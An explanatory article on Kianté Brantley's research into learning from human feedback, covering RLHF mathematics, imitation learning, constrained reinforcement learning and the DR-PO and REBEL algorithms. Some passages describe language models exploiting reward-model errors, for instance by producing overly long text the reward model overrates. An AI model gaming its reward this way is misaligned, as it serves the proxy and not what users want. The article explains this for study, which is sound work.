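# Kianté Brantley's research on learning from human feedback for language models

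## Who Kianté Brantley is and how language models learn from feedback

Kianté Brantley is an assistant professor of computer science at Harvard University and an investigator at Harvard's Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the scores they earn, and on imitation learning, in which it learns from an expert's demonstrations or corrections rather than from scores. Since about 2023, much of this work has been on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on the stage of training in which developers use feedback to change how a model responds. He has done nearly all of it with co-authors, including Wen Sun and Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University.

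### Career and stated aim

Brantley came to research from the US Department of Defense, where he held positions between 2010 and 2017, from a high-school work-study placement to data scientist, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024). The CV also lists degrees from the Community College of Baltimore County and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. He took his PhD under Hal Daumé III at the University of Maryland, College Park, with a thesis on keeping an expert in the loop while a system makes a series of decisions. During the PhD, he spent four summers at Microsoft Research. He was a postdoctoral researcher with Joachims at Cornell from 2022 to 2024 and joined Harvard on July 1, 2024, according to the engineering school's announcement, *SEAS welcomes new faculty in Computer Science, Applied Math* (2024). The Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025) credits him with "a central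 role" in the institute's research on reinforcement learning.

According to his Kempner Institute staff page, *Kianté Brantley*, he aims to reduce the "misalignment issues" of systems built on foundation models, through algorithms that learn from interactive feedback. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and then adapt it to many tasks. "Misalignment" here means a gap between what a model does and what its users want. Many AI safety researchers use the word for a less everyday problem, in which a capable system pursues its own goals against its developers' wishes. Brantley's web pages, his CV, and the slides and abstract of his main 2024 talk contain no statement about regulation or about AI risk in that larger sense.

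Brantley illustrates the narrower gap in the slides for *Learning from Interaction*, a talk he gave at eleven universities and Microsoft Research in 2024. In his example, a user pastes in a zucchini recipe and asks for a shopping list, but the model continues the recipe with a step to bake uncovered until the cheese melts. Brantley calls this an "objective alignment issue" because developers trained the model to predict the next word, while the user is testing its ability to follow an instruction. He quotes a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who observed that making language models bigger does not in itself make them better at following a user's intent. Brantley (2024) made the same point about machine learning generally in his abstract for the Princeton talk, writing that some obstacles to real-world use do not depend on the size of the model or the dataset. He described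 further training on live interactions as "one potential solution".

In the talk, Brantley also describes a second mismatch, which he presents as an old one. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, who had built a neural network that steered a vehicle, warned that examples of accurate driving were not enough, because the network also had to learn how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. A system trained only on an expert's examples gets no practice in the situations its own errors lead to. A better measure of what users want would not fix this, because the system has to act and receive feedback on what it did. On his website, Brantley has described his subject as settings with a feedback loop between a learning agent and the input it sees.

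More recently, in *Kianté Brantley Bio*, Brantley describes his goal as improving the decision-making capabilities of foundation models, which is as much about capability as alignment. His earlier description and this one both fit the algorithms, which train a model to score higher on whatever reward its developers supply. Depending on the reward, this can bring the model closer to what users want or simply make it better at mathematics.

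Before ChatGPT made RLHF widely known, Brantley was helping to organise a research community around user feedback. He co-organised two workshops called InterNLP, on interactive learning for natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language). At the *First Workshop on Interactive Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), he and seven co-organisers argued that the field's recent successes relied on large datasets and on models that stay fixed after training, which left little room for systems that adapt to one user's needs or let people correct errors as they appear. They wanted methods that learn from clicks, corrections and spoken instructions as well as from labels, and they asked how much effort each kind of feedback takes to give. They also saw evaluation as a major bottleneck because suitable datasets were scarce, so they invited work on simulated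 users as well as real ones. At the second workshop, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2022, Brantley, Dan and colleagues pointed out in *InterNLP* that most language applications involve people at some point, but common models were not built to learn from them through interaction.

### From next-word prediction to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) became the dominant method in this area. It trains a language model to score well on a second model that has learned people's preferences. Most of Brantley's work on language models modifies this procedure or replaces part of it.

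A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in view of the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The policy, written π, is the rule by which a system chooses its next action. For a language model, each action is a word, and the model's situation is the prompt plus the words already written. Unlike a robot's surroundings, this environment is predictable, because writing a word only adds that word to the text. The reward, a number that scores a response or an action, usually comes only when the response is complete.

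After pretraining on a large body of text, a language model continues documents rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of the same size with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

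That further training begins with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and developers adjust the model to make those responses more probable, word by word. This is the simplest form of imitation learning. It teaches the model one response to each prompt and includes no examples of what to avoid.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. In an example from Brantley's slides, the prompt asks for the median of 2, 3, 7, 8 and 10, and the person prefers the response "7" to "0". Choosing the better response is often easier than writing an ideal one, and each judgement applies to a response as a whole.

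Developers then fit a reward model, which learns from many such comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of two responses to the prompt x, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

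Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward that is higher by 1 gives about 0.73, and one that is higher by 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is logistic regression on the difference between two rewards.

Predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, and comparisons can't show how good a response is in absolute terms. The formula also gives each response a single score for everyone. Suppose 73% of people firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. The fitted difference in reward is 1, the same as if everyone mildly preferred A but their choices varied from day to day. The procedure treats the recorded choices as the standard of quality, which Brantley marks as an open problem in his slides.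 He notes that supervised fine-tuning assumes optimal demonstrations and the reward model assumes optimal preferences, and he lists learning from imperfect versions of both as future work.

### The KL-penalised objective

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well. Left unchecked, this goes wrong. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective": a model that pushes hard enough on it finds text that the reward model overrates, and excessive length is a familiar symptom. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from an anchor policy, commonly the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The quantity to maximise, for each prompt, is

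J(π) = (expected reward of responses from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)] over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The paper on REBEL, a training algorithm that Brantley co-developed, uses 1/η instead of β.

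This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_anchor(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the anchor's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

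The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and the highest attainable score is β · log Z(x).

In the median question, suppose the anchor gives "7" and "0" a probability of 0.5 each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The products are 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which sum to 1.86. Dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the optimally trained model still answers "0" more than a quarter of the time.

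| Policy | Expected reward | KL penalty (β = 1) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the anchor (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Best policy (0.73, 0.27) | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Always answer "7" (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Always giving the right answer earns the most reward but scores lowest on the objective, because at this strength the penalty is larger than the gain in reward. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives "7" a probability above 0.9999. With β = 10, that probability rises only slightly, to about 0.52. A low β is sensible when the reward is trustworthy, as when a program can check the answer, but risky when the reward is a rough guess at what people like.

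The best policy also depends on the anchor. If the anchor had given "7" a probability of only 0.01, the best policy at β = 1 would give it less than 0.03. If the anchor had given "7" zero probability, no reward could raise that probability, because the best policy's probability for each answer is a multiple of the anchor's. Theorists use the term "coverage" for a related requirement, that the training data give some probability to the good behaviour one hopes to learn. Much of the theory in Brantley's papers depends on an assumption of this kind.

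### PPO, GRPO and DPO

π* is hard to reach even with its formula, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even a short answer has more possible wordings than any computer could list. Practical methods instead approach π* by adjusting the model a little at a time. Two more terms help describe these methods. The value of a prompt is the expected reward for a response to it, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus that value. Under the anchor in the example, the value is 0.5, so "7" has an advantage of +0.5 and "0" has an advantage of −0.5.

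Brantley and his co-authors compare their own algorithms with three standard ones:

- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization) draws responses from the current model, estimates advantages with the help of a second network that predicts values, and makes responses with positive advantages more probable, while a clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) does without the value network: it draws several responses to the same prompt and measures each one's reward against the group's average.
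- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) does without a separate reward model and fits the policy straight to recorded comparisons.

DPO works because the formula for π* can be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)] + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their rewards. In the example, log(0.73/0.5) − log(0.27/0.5) is about 1, the original gap between the two rewards.

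PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, which train on responses from the current model, so the model must keep writing new text throughout training. DPO in its basic form is off-policy and trains on responses from an older or different model. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the model gets no feedback on its current mistakes. Pomerleau had the same worry about the driving network.

GRPO became popular for training models to reason, where an automatic check of the final answer can replace the reward model. But Lambert notes in the textbook's chapter on reasoning that models trained heavily on checkable answers still go through large amounts of RLHF.

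In his 2024 talk, Brantley complained that the algorithms used in the reinforcement learning stage are complex, unstable and hard to tune, and that text generation is an enormous search problem. REBEL and the later A\*-PO, both of which he co-developed, are meant to address the first complaint. They go back to the exact solution and turn the problem of finding it into a regression, which means fitting predicted numbers to observed ones.

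## Learning from demonstrations and under constraints

Most of Brantley's papers from before 2022 address two problems that also arise in RLHF. One is how a system can learn from a fixed set of examples without failing in situations the examples don't cover. The other is how to keep a system within limits while it pursues a reward. He and his co-authors tested their methods mainly on video games, simulated robots, grid worlds and small language tasks.

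### How small copying errors compound

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning applied to text. In behaviour cloning, developers record the situations, or states, that an expert met and train a policy to predict the expert's action in each. Pomerleau saw the weakness of this method in his driving network, because a good driver's record has almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. When the policy makes a small mistake, it enters a state that the data do not cover, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

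Suppose a task lasts T steps, each wrong action costs 1, and the copy errs at an average rate ε in the states the expert visits. If errors did not lead to more errors, the expected cost would be about εT. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved that the cost can reach εT², and gave a three-state example in which it does. In their example, the expert starts in state 0, moves to state 1 and stays there, so it never visits state 2.

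Suppose T = 100 and a copy makes the wrong first move one time in ten but is perfect in state 1. The first move is one of 100 steps, so the copy's average error rate on the expert's states is only 0.001. But the wrong move leads to state 2, where the copy has no data and may choose wrongly at every remaining step. Its expected cost is then about 0.1 × 100 = 10, a hundred times the 0.1 that an error rate of 0.001 would give over 100 steps.

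Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published a remedy called DAgger in 2011. The learner acts, and the expert gives the correct action for each state the learner reaches. The extra loss then grows with the number of steps, T, rather than with T², but the expert has to be available to label all those states. In slides titled *expert in the loop*, Brantley asks whether an algorithm could work "without needing an online queryable expert".

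### Disagreement as a cost

Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, DRIL, that needs only the original demonstrations and a chance to practise in the environment. It relies on the idea that several policies trained on the same demonstrations will agree where examples are plentiful and differ where there are none. Disagreement can therefore warn the learner that it has left the states the expert knew. The method has four steps:

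1. Draw five samples from the demonstrations, with replacement, and train one policy on each by behaviour cloning.
2. For a state s and an action a, measure how much the E policies differ in the probability they give to a. The measure is the variance, C(s, a) = (1/E) Σᵢ (πᵢ(a | s) − π̄(a | s))², where π̄ is their average.
3. Turn the variance into a cost of −1 if it is at or below a threshold and +1 if it is above. The threshold is a high percentile of the variances on the demonstrations themselves, the 98th in the main experiments.
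4. Train a further policy by alternating two updates: a behaviour-cloning step on the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning step that lowers the cost in the states the policy itself reaches.

Suppose three copies give an action probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92. Their average is 0.90 and the variance is (0 + 0.0004 + 0.0004)/3, or about 0.0003. If they give it 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the variance is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107. With a threshold of 0.01, the learner would receive a reward of 1 in the first case and a penalty of 1 in the second. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this keeps the learner close to behavior it has already learned, but the penalty here depends on which states the learner visits.

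The cloning step matters because low disagreement does not guarantee good behaviour. The paper gives the example of an expert who nearly always walks towards a goal but occasionally steps back. A learner that walks back and forth forever uses only actions that appear in the demonstrations, so the copies disagree little about what it does, but it never reaches the goal. Cloning penalises this behaviour because the expert rarely stepped back.

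### What the guarantee assumes

The authors prove that the learned policy's total cost J satisfies

J(learned policy) ≤ J(expert) + 3uκεT

Here u is the most that a single departure from the expert's action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε now measures how far the cost reached in training exceeds the lowest achievable cost. κ is the smallest value of α(U)/β(U) over all ways of splitting the states into a familiar set U and the rest. α(U) is the largest factor by which any policy available to the learner visits a state in U more often than the expert does, and β(U) is the smallest variance among the copies at any state outside U. κ is low when the expert covered the familiar states well and the copies clearly disagree everywhere else.

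In the three-state example, let U contain states 0 and 1. No policy visits them more often than the expert, so α is at most 1. The copies have no data on state 2, and if their probabilities there are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12. So κ is at most about 12, however long the task is. With u = 1 the bound is 36εT, which is smaller than cloning's εT² when the task is longer than 36 steps.

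The proof assumes a finite set of actions, a learner that can represent the expert's policy exactly, and a training procedure that always gets within ε of the lowest cost. It also uses the raw variance, whereas the larger experiments used the two-valued cost. The most doubtful part is β. In the example, the copies disagree because they are drawn at random from all policies consistent with the data. Neural networks trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake, and if they agree in even one unfamiliar state, κ can be so large that the guarantee is useless. The paper leaves the study of κ in a wider range of problems to future work.

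### Results on games and simulated robots

The authors first ran the three-state problem 500 times, with tasks of up to 500 steps. Cloning did well on average but very badly in some runs, while DRIL's cost stayed low throughout, even with one demonstration. They then tried six Atari games, using programs already trained with PPO as the experts and 1 to 20 recorded games as demonstrations. DRIL beat cloning in most of these settings. Removing parts of the method, in three of the games and with three demonstrations each, gave these scores:

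| Method | Space Invaders | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIL | 555.7 | 286.7 | 2033.4 |
| DRIL with the raw variance as cost | 421.8 | 70.9 | 1265.5 |
| DRIL without the cloning step | 102.1 | 78.3 | 538.4 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 257.0 | 2.7 | 689.7 |

The raw variance is never negative, so a learner can reduce its total cost by ending the game early. The authors suggest this as one reason for the lower scores in the second row.

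They also tried GAIL, a 2016 method that trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for behaviour the network classifies as the expert's. They could not get GAIL to work on Atari, even after searching over settings, so behavioural cloning is the only meaningful comparison there.

On six simulated control tasks, such as walking and landing a spacecraft, DRIL had less room to improve on cloning, which in several tasks matched the expert with as few as three demonstrations. DRIL did about as well as cloning on most tasks and better on Walker2D, a two-legged walker, when it had one, three or five demonstrations. GAIL did somewhat better than DRIL on two tasks and worse than both DRIL and cloning on two others.

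An independent test supports the method when demonstrations are scarce. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, reproduced the Breakout result, in which DRIL scored 355 from one demonstration and cloning scored 5. They then tested the method on CarRacing, a driving game with continuous steering where an average of 900 counts as success, using two programs as experts and two kinds of learner. With one demonstration, DRIL raised the best average from 216 to 348 for one expert and from 161 to 341 for the other. With 20 demonstrations, it raised the average from 758 to 802 for one expert but scored below cloning for the other, 738 against 794.

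Petrazzini and Antonelo took those figures from the best point in training, which they picked using the game's true score, something an imitation learner is supposed to do without. By the end of training, the learner that had reached 802 scored only 218. Larger ensembles and changes to the reward did not prevent the decline. For one kind of learner, the copies often agreed even while the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the reward hardly varied and gave little guidance. A small β describes this failure. The researchers trained only once per setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

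Brantley and colleagues end the 2020 paper by suggesting, without testing it, that DRIL could fine-tune language and translation models, whose text can become less coherent as their errors lead them away from their training data.

### Imitation in language tasks

*Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (Welleck, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) used imitation learning to train models that choose the order in which they write words. The model starts with any word and then fills in the words to its left and right, so the sentence grows as a tree. In one example, it wrote "how are you?" starting from "are". The training data contain the finished sentence but no order, so an automatic expert accepts any word that still leads to the right sentence. As training goes on, the expert gives more weight to words the model already rates as likely. On German-to-English translation, the best model of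 this kind scored 24.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, against 28.0 for ordinary left-to-right writing. The two approaches nearly tied at putting shuffled words back in order, scoring 46.0 and 46.3. The researchers trained the models on states the expert visits because this worked better in early trials than training on states the model visits, so compounding errors are not always the main difficulty.

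*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) introduces LEAQI, an algorithm that keeps the expert available but asks it for fewer labels. LEAQI labels text one word at a time, for example marking which words belong to names. When the model is uncertain about a word, a second classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with a simple heuristic, such as a list of known names. LEAQI asks the expert if the classifier predicts disagreement and otherwise uses the heuristic's label. It also asks the expert at random some of the time, because wrong predictions of agreement would otherwise go undetected. Without these random checks, the model learned faster but ended up less accurate on two of the three tasks. LEAQI asked for the fewest labels of all the methods compared and usually matched or beat their accuracy, though on names it stayed slightly less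 accurate than a version without the heuristic. The experiments used a simulated expert and counted only the words it labelled, although a person would also have to read the sentence.

*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (Chang, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) introduced AILBoost, a later method in the same family as GAIL. AILBoost can learn from behaviour recorded under older versions of the policy, which earlier methods had no principled way to do. The paper reports the best results at the time on a standard set of simulated control tasks when the learner receives exact measurements, and the method also works from images.

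*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) combines imitation and reward-seeking in one mathematical object. This object records the future features each possible policy would lead to, so a planner can read off the best policy for a new reward or one that imitates a new demonstration. Brantley and his colleagues computed it only for small environments with known rules, and they say their implementation does not scale to large ones.

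### Limits instead of penalties

Sometimes a reward is easy to write down but leaves something out: a delivery robot should be quick, but it should also rarely hit anything. The usual fix is to subtract a penalty for each collision. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, instead let the developer set a limit. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

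expected total use of resource i ≤ ξᵢ, for every resource i

A "resource" can be anything the learner should not use too much of, such as fuel, money or unsafe actions.

Suppose the robot has a fast route with a reward of 10, on which it hits something 20% of the time, and a slow route with a reward of 6 and no collisions. With a penalty of λ per collision, the fast route scores 10 − 0.2λ on average. The robot always takes it if λ is below 20 and never if λ is above 20. If the developer can accept collisions on 10% of trips, the best plan is to take each route half the time, for an average reward of 8. No penalty makes that plan score higher than every other, because at λ = 20 all mixtures of the routes score the same.

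The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. If the rewards for both routes double, the tipping point rises to 40, and a penalty of 30 no longer prevents collisions. A limit of 10% means the same thing at either scale.

An algorithm can still use penalties internally, working out their size itself from the limit the developer chooses. In the experiments, the planner raises the penalty on a resource when planned use is above the limit, lowers it when planned use is below, and mixes the policies it finds along the way.

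### Learning through optimism

At the start, the learner does not know how much reward each action earns, how much of each resource it uses, or where it leads. Brantley and colleagues' algorithm, ConRL, updates its estimates of all three after every episode. It then adds a bonus to each estimated reward and subtracts the same bonus from each estimated resource use. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, so an action tried 4 times gets a bonus about ten times as large as one tried 400 times. The planner therefore treats little-tried actions as earning more reward and using fewer resources than estimated, and includes them in its plans. By trying them, the learner either discovers something useful or gathers enough data for the bonus to fade.

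This makes exploration efficient but incautious, because the learner presumes that untested actions are safe. The authors warn that a method that explores without prior data will inevitably break its limits sometimes. They consider this tolerable for an advertising budget but not for prescribing drugs or driving passengers, where developers may have to collect data beforehand, however expensive that is.

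The theory bounds two kinds of regret. Reward regret is how far the average reward so far lies below that of the best policy within the limits, and consumption regret is how far average use so far lies above a limit. With high probability, after k episodes, both are at most roughly

H^2.5 · S · √A / √k

for episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that fades faster. The bound holds at every point in training, and a hundred times as many episodes makes it ten times smaller. The version published at the NeurIPS conference had the wrong dependence on H, which the authors later corrected.

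The rate of improvement is more informative than the size of the bound. With 30 steps, ten states and four actions, and still ignoring constants, the bound is not useful until after more than ten million episodes. It also applies to averages, so single episodes can exceed a limit, and the total excess can keep growing even as the average excess shrinks.

The paper extends this result in two directions:

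- **The concave-convex setting** allows diminishing returns, in which each extra unit of reward is worth less than the one before. It also allows limits on combinations of resources, such as a rule that the use of two routes must stay within 10 percentage points of each other. The regret bounds are the same up to a constant factor, which for consumption includes the number of resources.
- **The knapsack setting** gives each resource a total budget for the whole of training, which the learner must not exceed. The algorithm plans for slightly less than the budget, and the learner can sit out an episode, earning and using nothing. If the budget is 10,000 and the bound on learning error is 1,000, the algorithm holds back 10%. The guarantee is useful only when the budget is large compared with that error, which grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

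### What the authors tested, and what a limit requires

The experiments used two grid worlds with 30-step episodes, in which one action in ten was replaced by a random one. In Mars rover, the learner must reach a goal without hitting rocks. In Box, it must push a box to a goal while keeping it out of corners. Brantley and his co-authors compared ConRL with RCPO and with ApproPO, an earlier method that Brantley also co-developed. Over ten runs, ConRL needed far fewer episodes to learn to solve both tasks within the limits, and used much less of the limited resource while learning. It also beat TFW-UCRL2, a method that learns in one continuous run, on Mars rover, the only task small enough for that method. Both tasks had simple limits on average resource use. The team knew of no standard tests for the concave-convex and knapsack settings, so the results for those settings are theoretical.

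None of these experiments involved a language model, and the theory covers only problems small enough that every state can be listed. ConRL also needs the developer to set each limit in advance and measure use at every step. That is easy for fuel or response length. Measuring something like rudeness would require another model, and a policy could learn to exploit that model's mistakes just as it can exploit a reward model's.

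*Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (Brantley, Fang and colleagues, 2023) treats each search or recommendation ranking as an action that both serves the current user and makes progress towards longer-term targets. The system has to balance that progress against the ranking's usefulness, which depends on how relevant the items are and where they appear.

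## Training language models on human preferences

In 2022, Brantley and his co-authors turned to training language models on rewards. Researchers then disagreed about whether reinforcement learning was stable enough to be worth using on text, though the spread of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has since shown that it is. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy et al., 2022) introduced a software library, a benchmark of seven writing tasks with rewards, and NLPO, a version of PPO that excludes words to which the model assigns very low probability. In the paper's tests, a 220-million-parameter model trained with both demonstrations and NLPO beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone.

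In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), Jonathan Chang, Brantley and colleagues added a second language model to guide the one being trained. Either model could begin a response, and the other would finish it.

Brantley also worked with Ge Gao, Joachims and others on *Policy-Gradient Training of Language Models for Ranking* (2023). The paper's method treats a language model's document scores as probabilities over rankings and trains the model directly on the quality of the rankings it produces. The method markedly improved search results when training and testing used the same measure of ranking quality.

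### Restarting from a partial text

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, replaced the guide with text that already exists. In ordinary RLHF, the model writes every practice response from the prompt onwards. Their method, DR-PO, uses resets: the model starts from a partial text in a dataset and continues it. It works as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to recorded preferences.
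2. Pick a response from the dataset and cut it off at a random word.
3. Give the model the prompt and the text before the cut, and let it write the rest.
4. Score the result with the reward model and subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.
5. After a batch of such attempts, update the policy with PPO and return to step 2.

For the median question, the dataset might contain "In order, the numbers are 2, 3, 7, 8, 10, so the median is 7." A reset could start the model after "2, 3, 7, 8, 10", so it only has to get the last step right. Resetting a robot in the middle of a movement is hard, but resetting a language model only requires giving it the partial text as input.

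A standard identity explains why this helps. Let π\* be some good policy, π the learner's, and J the expected reward. Then

J(π\*) − J(π) = Σₕ E[Q(s, next word from π\*) − Q(s, next word from π)]

Here, s is a partial text that π\* has written up to step h, and Q is the expected final reward if π writes everything after the next word. The learner can therefore match π\* by choosing well in the partial texts that π\* would write. A weak learner starting from the prompt may seldom reach these texts, but resets let it start from them if the dataset contains them. DAgger instead trains the learner in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

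### Coverage and the KL penalty

Chang and colleagues prove that DR-PO, with enough data, does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, measured by people's true preferences rather than by the reward model. Leaving out a term that fades with more updates, the shortfall is at most

(√C_good + √C_near) · ε_reward + 2H · √C_step · ε_value + β · H · log C_step

H is the length of a response. The two ε terms are the errors in the reward model and in the estimates of Q, and they shrink with more data. C_good is the largest factor by which the good policy is more likely than the supervised model to write any response, and C_step is the same factor for a single step. C_near is the factor for any policy the KL penalty lets the learner reach.

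These factors can be enormous. The summaries in the experiments have up to 53 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the good policy gave every token of a 53-token summary twice the probability that the supervised model gives it, C_good would be at least 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. The bound would be useless unless the reward model's error were below about one hundred-millionth. The paper's appendix gives a weaker condition, which requires only that the reward model's errors not be much larger on the good policy's responses than on the data.

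The KL penalty limits both C_near and exploitation of the reward model by keeping the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Chang and colleagues prove that after t − 1 updates, the policy's KL from the supervised model is at most (t − 1) · r_max/β at any point in a text, where r_max is the highest possible reward. Doubling β halves this limit, but it also doubles the last term of the bound, because a stronger penalty limits how far the policy can move toward better responses. Even a policy within the limit can exploit some of the reward model's errors.

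The theory assumes that the model is reset to text from the supervised model and updated with natural policy gradient, an older method than PPO. The main experiments instead reset to human-written summaries and used PPO for the updates.

### DR-PO's results

The main task was to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Among models with 2.8 billion parameters, the one trained with DR-PO won 70.2% of comparisons, PPO 62.3%, DPO 52.6% and the supervised model 31.6%. DR-PO's KL divergence from the supervised model was almost the same as PPO's (16.8 against 16.3), so its higher win rate did not come from moving much further from that model.

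The researchers then varied the share of attempts that began with a reset. Win rates rose unevenly, from 60.7% with no resets to 66.5% with half and 68.5% with all, in a single training run per setting. DR-PO also led on news articles, which were not used in reward training. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to human ones 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO.

On Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, in which a model should give useful answers without causing harm, DR-PO had the highest GPT-4 win rate at all three model sizes tested (125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters). PPO and DR-PO improved more than the other methods when model size increased from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

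### REBEL: fitting differences in reward

DR-PO changes where the model starts generating text during training, but still uses PPO to update the model. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO. Training a language model with PPO requires holding four large models in memory, including a value network. REBEL removes the value network and PPO's clipping rule.

Its loss follows from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Taking logarithms gives, for each response y to a prompt,

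log[π_new(y) / π_old(y)] = r(y)/β − log Z

As in DPO, subtracting the equation for a second response y′ removes the unknown normaliser Z:

log[π_new(y) / π_old(y)] − log[π_new(y′) / π_old(y′)] = [r(y) − r(y′)]/β

REBEL draws two responses from the current model, scores both, and adjusts the model to make the two sides as nearly equal as possible. The loss for each pair is the square of

β · (difference in log-probability changes) − (difference in rewards)

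In the median example, "7" and "0" start with probabilities of 0.5 each, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1. If the model does not change, the first term is 0 and the loss is (0 − 1)² = 1. At the best policy, the log-probability of "7" has risen by 0.38 and that of "0" has fallen by 0.62. The first term is the difference between these changes, which is 1, so the loss is 0. If the probabilities move further, to 0.9 and 0.1, the first term rises to about 2.2 and the loss to about 1.4. The loss therefore discourages overly large steps without using clipping.

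REBEL penalises each update for moving away from the current policy, which changes after every round, so the penalty limits each step but not the total change. Solving the example exactly would raise the probability of "7" from 0.5 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. In the summarisation runs, Gao and colleagues therefore added a second KL penalty, with strength 0.05, for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

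They prove that after T rounds, the best policy found so far falls short of any covered policy by at most about

√(1/T) + √(C · ε)

where ε is the average squared error of the regression and C measures coverage. This turns a reinforcement learning problem into a prediction problem, though only for responses that the training data make reasonably likely. The authors also show that natural policy gradient, which PPO approximates, amounts to solving REBEL's regression roughly, in one step.

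The paper extends the method to preferences that no single reward can describe. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, any set of scores gets at least one comparison wrong. The extension uses a model that predicts which of two responses wins, and rewards a response for its expected win rate against the current policy. The guarantee then requires data that cover every rival policy, not just one good policy. Gao and colleagues did not test this version.

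### How REBEL compares with PPO

On the Reddit task, REBEL had a higher win rate than PPO at all three sizes:

| Parameters | REBEL win rate | PPO win rate | REBEL KL | PPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 55.1% | 51.7% | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 70.2% | 67.4% | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| 6.9 billion | 78.1% | 77.6% | – | – |

At the two smaller sizes, REBEL's leads over PPO are a little over twice the standard deviation between training runs, but REBEL also moved further from the supervised model. At the largest size, the PPO figure comes from another team's paper, and the half-point gap is well within the noise. REBEL matched or slightly beat PPO while using less time and memory.

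A comparison with iterative DPO is more informative about the loss itself, because both methods draw new pairs from the current model and score them with the same reward model. Iterative DPO uses only which response scored higher, not by how much. Its win rates at the two smaller model sizes were 47.2% and 63.1%, seven or eight points below REBEL's, which suggests that the size of the reward gap is useful.

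REBEL can also be hard to tune, even though it adds only one new setting, β. At 2.8 billion parameters, halving β from 1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 70.2% to 62.5%, and raising β to about 1.4 lowered it to 59.9%. Both win rates are below PPO's.

### GPT-4 as the judge

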